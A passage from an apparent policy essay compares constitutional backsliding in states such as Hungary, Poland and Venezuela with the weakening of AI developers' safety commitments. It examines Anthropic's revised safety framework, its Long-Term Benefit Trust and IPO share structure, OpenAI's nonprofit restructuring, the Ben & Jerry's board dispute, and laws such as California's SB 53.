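Together, the answers suggest that Anthropic learned that its thresholds worked badly and that competition eroded its promise to pause. The revision made a sensible repair but also removed the policy's most demanding rule, so describing it only as learning or only as erosion would be misleading.

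### Anthropic's slowdown in November 2026

Although Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier, it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). It also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei, who announced the delay on November 30, said no safety incident or suspected incident had prompted it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had raised the standards it required before training and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

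This counts against the expectation that the company would race ahead once it dropped the commitment. Zvi promised in the spring to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Whether six weeks qualifies is debatable, though Amodei called it substantial given that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The episode supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without a rule that forces it to.

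Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Acting on its own, Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days, which it may lengthen. Version 3.4 contains no such waiting period. Anthropic says it will postpone training further if it is not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January, and it will make that judgement itself.

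## Comparison: which tactics carry over from states to AI developers

Most tactics of legal backsliding have a counterpart at AI developers, but several are ways around entrenched rules, and developers have entrenched very little. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause without any of the tactics that governments have used against constitutions, because its board could vote for a new text. Ways around entrenched rules would matter more if a developer made its commitments harder to change.

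### Changing the document

Hungary's government needed two-thirds of parliament to amend the constitution, while Anthropic needs only a board vote to amend its safety framework. Besides removing the pause, the February 2026 revision dropped radiological and nuclear risks, and GovAI notes that Anthropic did not explain why it dropped them. Amending the framework would be harder if someone outside the company had to consent, or if outsiders had time to object before a change took effect. A waiting period is easier to adopt than a veto, because the company doesn't have to find an outsider it trusts to hold one.

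Hungary also repealed its four-fifths rule by a two-thirds vote. Anthropic's board could similarly drop its duty to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before amending the policy, but it has little reason to do so while the Trust's advice isn't binding.

Anthropic has, however, changed a voting rule in its certificate of incorporation (its charter). According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), earlier versions required certain matters to be approved by either 61 percent of directors or the director elected by preferred shareholders. The version in force in early October 2026 had no such requirement. On a full board of seven, 61 percent means five directors, so the four whom the Trust elects could not have reached that threshold alone. The change seems to have removed a check held by investors and may even have strengthened the Trust. A company can protect such a rule by requiring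 the same approval to repeal it, as South Africa's constitution does.

Replacing a constitution, as Chávez did in Venezuela, is a major event. The difference between replacement and amendment hardly matters for a developer's safety policy, because the developer can withdraw one policy and publish another by the same vote that it needs for a small amendment. The difference matters more for a company's legal structure, which OpenAI replaced in 2025. To make replacement harder, the drafters could apply the amendment procedure to any policy on a given subject, such as releasing dangerous models, so that it would still apply if the company renamed the policy.

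### Changing who applies it

Hungary's government enlarged the Constitutional Court and filled it with supporters. Anthropic's safety framework has no equivalent court, because the company itself judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. The tactic applies to the bodies that oversee the framework, such as boards, trusts and safety committees. Directors who clashed with management or owners lost their seats at OpenAI in 2023 and later at the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. Members of these bodies are harder to replace if they choose their own successors and if a court can review the reasons for removing them.

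Honduras's Supreme Court removed an unamendable term limit by declaring it invalid. A developer can avoid an obligation more quietly by judging that a model falls short of the threshold that triggers it. Anthropic clearly has this discretion, but its uncertain judgements about AI research don't prove that the company has abused it. Outside evaluators would make abuse harder if they could see the unpublished evidence and publish their own conclusions. Anthropic argues that broad external review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI replies that a commitment to work with such organisations would help to create them. Anthropic has since promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, as Zvi notes in his reading of its share-offering documents.

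A body can also lose its power because nobody fills its seats or gives it the resources it needs. Poland's coalition left three seats on the Constitutional Tribunal empty for about 15 months. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that share, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

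A vacancy at Anthropic shows how much one seat can matter even when nobody intends harm. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, but loops reports that one of the four resigned in May 2026 and that the Trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three others, and the chief executive normally breaks ties. The Trust could have filled the seat, so nobody took its majority away. A deadline for filling vacancies would help, as would a budget that management can't cut.

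Unwritten norms are harder to protect. US senators changed how they confirm judges without amending the constitution, and Anthropic weakened its policy although many people had expected embarrassment to prevent it. Writing such a norm into the policy would help only a little, since the board could amend the policy. Critics can make a norm harder to break by recording what a company and its staff say about a commitment when they recruit employees or lobby legislators.

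| Tactic | Example from a state | Counterpart at a company | Documented or possible | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the text | Hungary, 2013 | Anthropic removes its pause commitment | Documented | Outside consent, or a waiting period |
| Change the amendment rule | Hungary, 2010 | Anthropic's board drops its duty to consult the Trust | Possible; Anthropic has changed another voting rule | A rule that covers its own repeal |
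| Replace the document | Venezuela, 1999 | A new policy, or a new corporate structure as at OpenAI | Documented | A procedure tied to the subject, whatever the document's name |
| Pack the reviewing body | Hungary, 2011 | Directors lose their seats after a conflict | Documented for boards | Self-chosen successors, and removal only for reviewable reasons |
| Reinterpret the rule | Honduras, 2015 | The developer judges that a threshold is not met | Discretion documented, abuse only possible | Outside evaluators who can publish |
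| Leave posts vacant or underfunded | Poland, 2024–2026 | OpenAI's safety team does not get its promised computing power | Reported | Deadlines for appointments and guaranteed budgets |
| Break an unwritten norm | United States, 2016–2017 | Anthropic weakens a promise that many thought firm | Documented | A public record of what the company said it meant |

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

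The Trust has five trustees, whom Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as insulated from financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In January 2026, for example, the Trust announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining it (Anthropic, 2026). Because the trustees choose one another, the company can't easily pack the Trust, but the short terms would let a majority of trustees get rid of a colleague quickly.

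Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and its new structure divides control between two special shares. The Trust's Class T share generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's October registration statement. The seven co-founders jointly control a Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the share's voting weight adjusts when the company issues more stock, so selling shares to the public doesn't dilute the founders' majority. Fidesz had to win an election before Hungary's electoral system turned its votes into a supermajority, whereas Anthropic's founders have their majority by right for as long as the Class F share exists.

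The Trust's majority on the board may depend on a single seat. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a compilation of news reports, says the Trust elects three directors directly and other stockholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent before that director is appointed or removed. Head Topics expects the founders to control the committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, will sit on it. If these accounts are right, the founders could block the Trust's nominee for the seventh seat, leaving the Trust with three of the other six.

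It is harder to establish who can amend or override the Trust. Before the listing, AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders opposed. Morley and colleagues present the stockholders' power as a safeguard against the trustees.

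In October, loops found no such override in the company's certificate. Turning the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stockholders. Any way to dissolve the Trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. An unpublished voting agreement might also have limited whom the Trust could appoint. Anthropic planned further changes to its certificate for the listing, and Zvi reads the new structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Employees get their own class of shares, which votes only on limited matters.

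If Zvi is right, the Trust is well protected against outside investors but much less protected against the people who run the company. That may suit a company whose founders care more about its mission than its investors do. But this arrangement offers little protection if the founders change their minds, which is the case entrenchment is supposed to cover.

The founders' share can also lapse. According to Libnanews, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes the share back without payment. The Trust would keep its right to appoint directors. KSL reports that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which it compares to the US Senate's. An investor who wanted to replace the directors would have to wait through several elections.

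Even a secure Trust would protect the safety framework only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop an amendment, they would have to elect directors who would vote against it or remove some who would vote for it. Directors may take the trustees' advice more seriously because of that power, but the trustees can't replace directors in time to stop a change they learn about late. Zvi thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. A simpler way to protect the text would be to give the Trust a vote on amendments.

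### OpenAI's nonprofit

The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had stronger formal powers than Anthropic's Trust. Its board governed the whole organisation and could dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

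The rule that gave OpenAI's board its power remained in force throughout the crisis. The directors had the legal right to choose a chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone work for the one they chose. Many employees also had a financial stake in the outcome, because they hoped to sell shares in a planned transaction that the crisis put at risk. Political opposition often protects entrenched rules in states, but at OpenAI, opposition from employees undermined the board's use of one.

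The board's conduct also contributed to its defeat. It gave the staff very little explanation for dismissing Altman, and a later review by a law firm concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that his behaviour did not require his removal. The directors might have kept more support if they could have pointed to a specific breach of a safety commitment. One badly explained dismissal doesn't prove that a board will always lose to its employees and investors.

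The nonprofit did better in 2025, when public officials were involved. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. They allowed a revised version to go ahead in October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a public purpose. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors.

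OpenAI also gave the attorneys general several undertakings:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- A safety committee stays within the Foundation and can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

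The committee makes reinterpretation much less useful, because it can stop a release even if management judges that the model falls below every threshold. The company's directors also can't abolish the committee, because it belongs to the Foundation.

Overlapping membership is the main weakness. When the restructuring took effect, everyone on the Foundation's board except the safety committee's chair also sat on the company's board, so most of the Foundation's directors were overseeing their own decisions. OpenAI committed to having at least two Foundation directors without a seat on the company's board within a year, but two people can't outvote the rest. Advance notice is also weaker than a veto. It gives an attorney general time to threaten a lawsuit, but how seriously the company takes that threat may depend on who won the last election for the office.

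### Ben & Jerry's independent board

A contract can protect a company's mission against a new owner. When Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield sold Ben & Jerry's to the consumer goods group Unilever in 2000, for a reported $326 million, Unilever agreed to keep an independent board to lead the social mission and protect the brand's integrity. The arrangement lasted more than two decades, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*.

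The arrangement between Ben & Jerry's and Unilever came under strain before the present dispute. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, who continued the sales. The board kept its formal role, but Unilever had bypassed the decision. The board sued, and the two sides settled. In 2024 they returned to court over the board's claim that Unilever was silencing the company's political statements.

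In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magic Baltimore reports that Magnum had removed all the independent directors by January 1. Magnum disputes the word "removed" and says the directors had become ineligible, some for exceeding term limits and others for alleged misconduct. The independent board calls the directors' removal a coordinated dismantling that violated the merger agreement.

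Magnum stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that the company had funded, and in March the foundation won permission to join the lawsuit. In Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, the head of the foundation's trustees accuses Magnum of using governance rules and money against commitments it now finds inconvenient. Magnum told Marrow that it remained committed to funding the foundation and that its changes followed the merger agreement and normal corporate practice.

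On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed major portions of the suit (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Magnum welcomed the ruling (Mishra, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*, 2026). Cohen told Wells-Spackman that the dispute was about whether the company "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). In September, Magnum accused the former chair, Anuradha Mittal, of abusive and discriminatory behaviour (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

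Magnum's case has some merit, since term limits are a normal part of good governance and misconduct can justify removing a director. But Hungary's retirement age for judges was also a general rule that in practice removed particular people. In both cases, it matters who wrote the eligibility rule and whether the owner or government applied it to people already in office. The merger agreement could have prevented much of this argument by setting the eligibility rules in advance and letting someone outside the company decide disputed cases.

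The contract still gave the directors a claim they could take to a judge, which an internal safety committee usually lacks. It also helped keep the independent board in place for over 20 years, much longer than any AI developer's safety framework has existed. Its weakness was that the directors and the foundation both depended on the company they were challenging. An AI developer copying the model could sign its contract with an organisation that has its own money and whose members the developer can't disqualify.

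### Laws that a developer cannot amend

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some safety frameworks legally binding. It applies in full to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law also bars materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

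New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows much the same approach and also requires developers to publish material revisions to their frameworks. Illinois' SB 315 adds outside audits.

These laws make it riskier to leave a strong promise in a framework and ignore it. But SB 53 lets the developer set most thresholds, decide what happens when a model crosses one, and choose when to rewrite the framework. A developer could replace a duty to pause with a duty to publish a report, as long as it explained the change on time. Anthropic's own deadline is to publish a change by the day it takes effect, which is stricter than California's 30 days.

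The laws could encourage weaker promises. If breaking a framework becomes expensive while amending it stays easy, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less. GovAI notes that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations. With this arrangement, a developer can keep its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and put only the promises it is most confident of keeping in the document that the law enforces.

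An audit doesn't solve this problem if the auditor only checks whether the developer followed its current framework. In 2024 such an auditor would have caught Anthropic's late evaluations, but not the change that then doubled the time allowed. Anthropic already has a third party review its compliance with its main procedural commitments every year. Such reviews would be more informative if they also compared the current framework with earlier versions and reported which duties the developer had removed.

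The laws therefore do more to stop a developer from bypassing its framework than from amending it. Legislators could address amendments by requiring public notice before a developer weakens its framework, or by setting minimum safeguards in the statute. Minimum safeguards would offer much more protection, but legislators would have to write thresholds that Anthropic says it has struggled to define.

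### Whether companies are worse placed than states

*The Enlightened Absolutists* uses the example of Frederick the Great to compare an AI developer directly with a state. But a company differs from a kingdom or an elected government in ways that could make its commitments weaker or stronger.

One reason for pessimism is that a company can abandon its commitments faster than a state can. Fidesz needed about three years to capture Hungary's Constitutional Court, but a board can replace a safety framework in one meeting. Outsiders may not see the evidence about an unreleased model, and the employees who do see it depend on the company for their pay. Many also own shares, so they lose money if the company slows down.

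Presidents who tried to amend term limits often failed because the public resisted. A developer has no comparable public that can vote its leaders out. Stockholders vote, but at Anthropic the founders' share is large enough to decide most ordinary votes. A change of leadership also helps less at a developer. A president's motive for evading a term limit usually disappears when that president leaves, but a new chief executive will face the same competitive pressure as the last one.

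Companies, like countries, can sometimes change which courts and laws apply to them. Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down its chief executive's pay package. A country that leaves an international court gives up much more than a company that makes such a move.

An optimist can answer that a company, unlike a national parliament, can't amend the laws that govern it. Fidesz overruled Hungary's Constitutional Court by changing the constitution, but Anthropic's board can't change Delaware law to overrule a Delaware judge. Poland is the closest comparison because its government, like any company, was subject to a court it didn't control. The EU's Court of Justice helped keep the head of Poland's Supreme Court in her job while PiS controlled the national government.

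A company can bind itself by signing a contract with an outsider, who can sue if the company breaks it. The company can't cancel that contract by amending its own policy, whereas a parliament can usually repeal a promise that an earlier parliament made by statute. Companies also have no general election that gives one party the power to rewrite everything, and a chief executive can't claim a mandate from the people to ignore a court.

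Under Delaware law, listing on a stock exchange makes it easier for stockholders to sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. In a private company, they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares to sue. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL cites for Anthropic, 2 percent would be worth $30 billion, so many more investors can now meet the requirement. But such a case would be hard to win, because the law gives directors wide discretion over how to strike the balance. People who hold no stock can't bring this kind of suit, even if an unsafe model would harm them.

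The optimist's case depends on someone outside the company having a legal right to enforce the promise. A court can't restore Anthropic's pause commitment if Anthropic was free to delete it. The pessimist is right about promises that a developer writes, interprets and amends alone, and companies that rely on them are in a worse position to prevent backsliding than most of the states in the research. A developer could do better than many of those states if the same promise were in a contract or a statute. Even then the protection would not be permanent, since companies can lobby for a weaker statute and Congress could override state laws.
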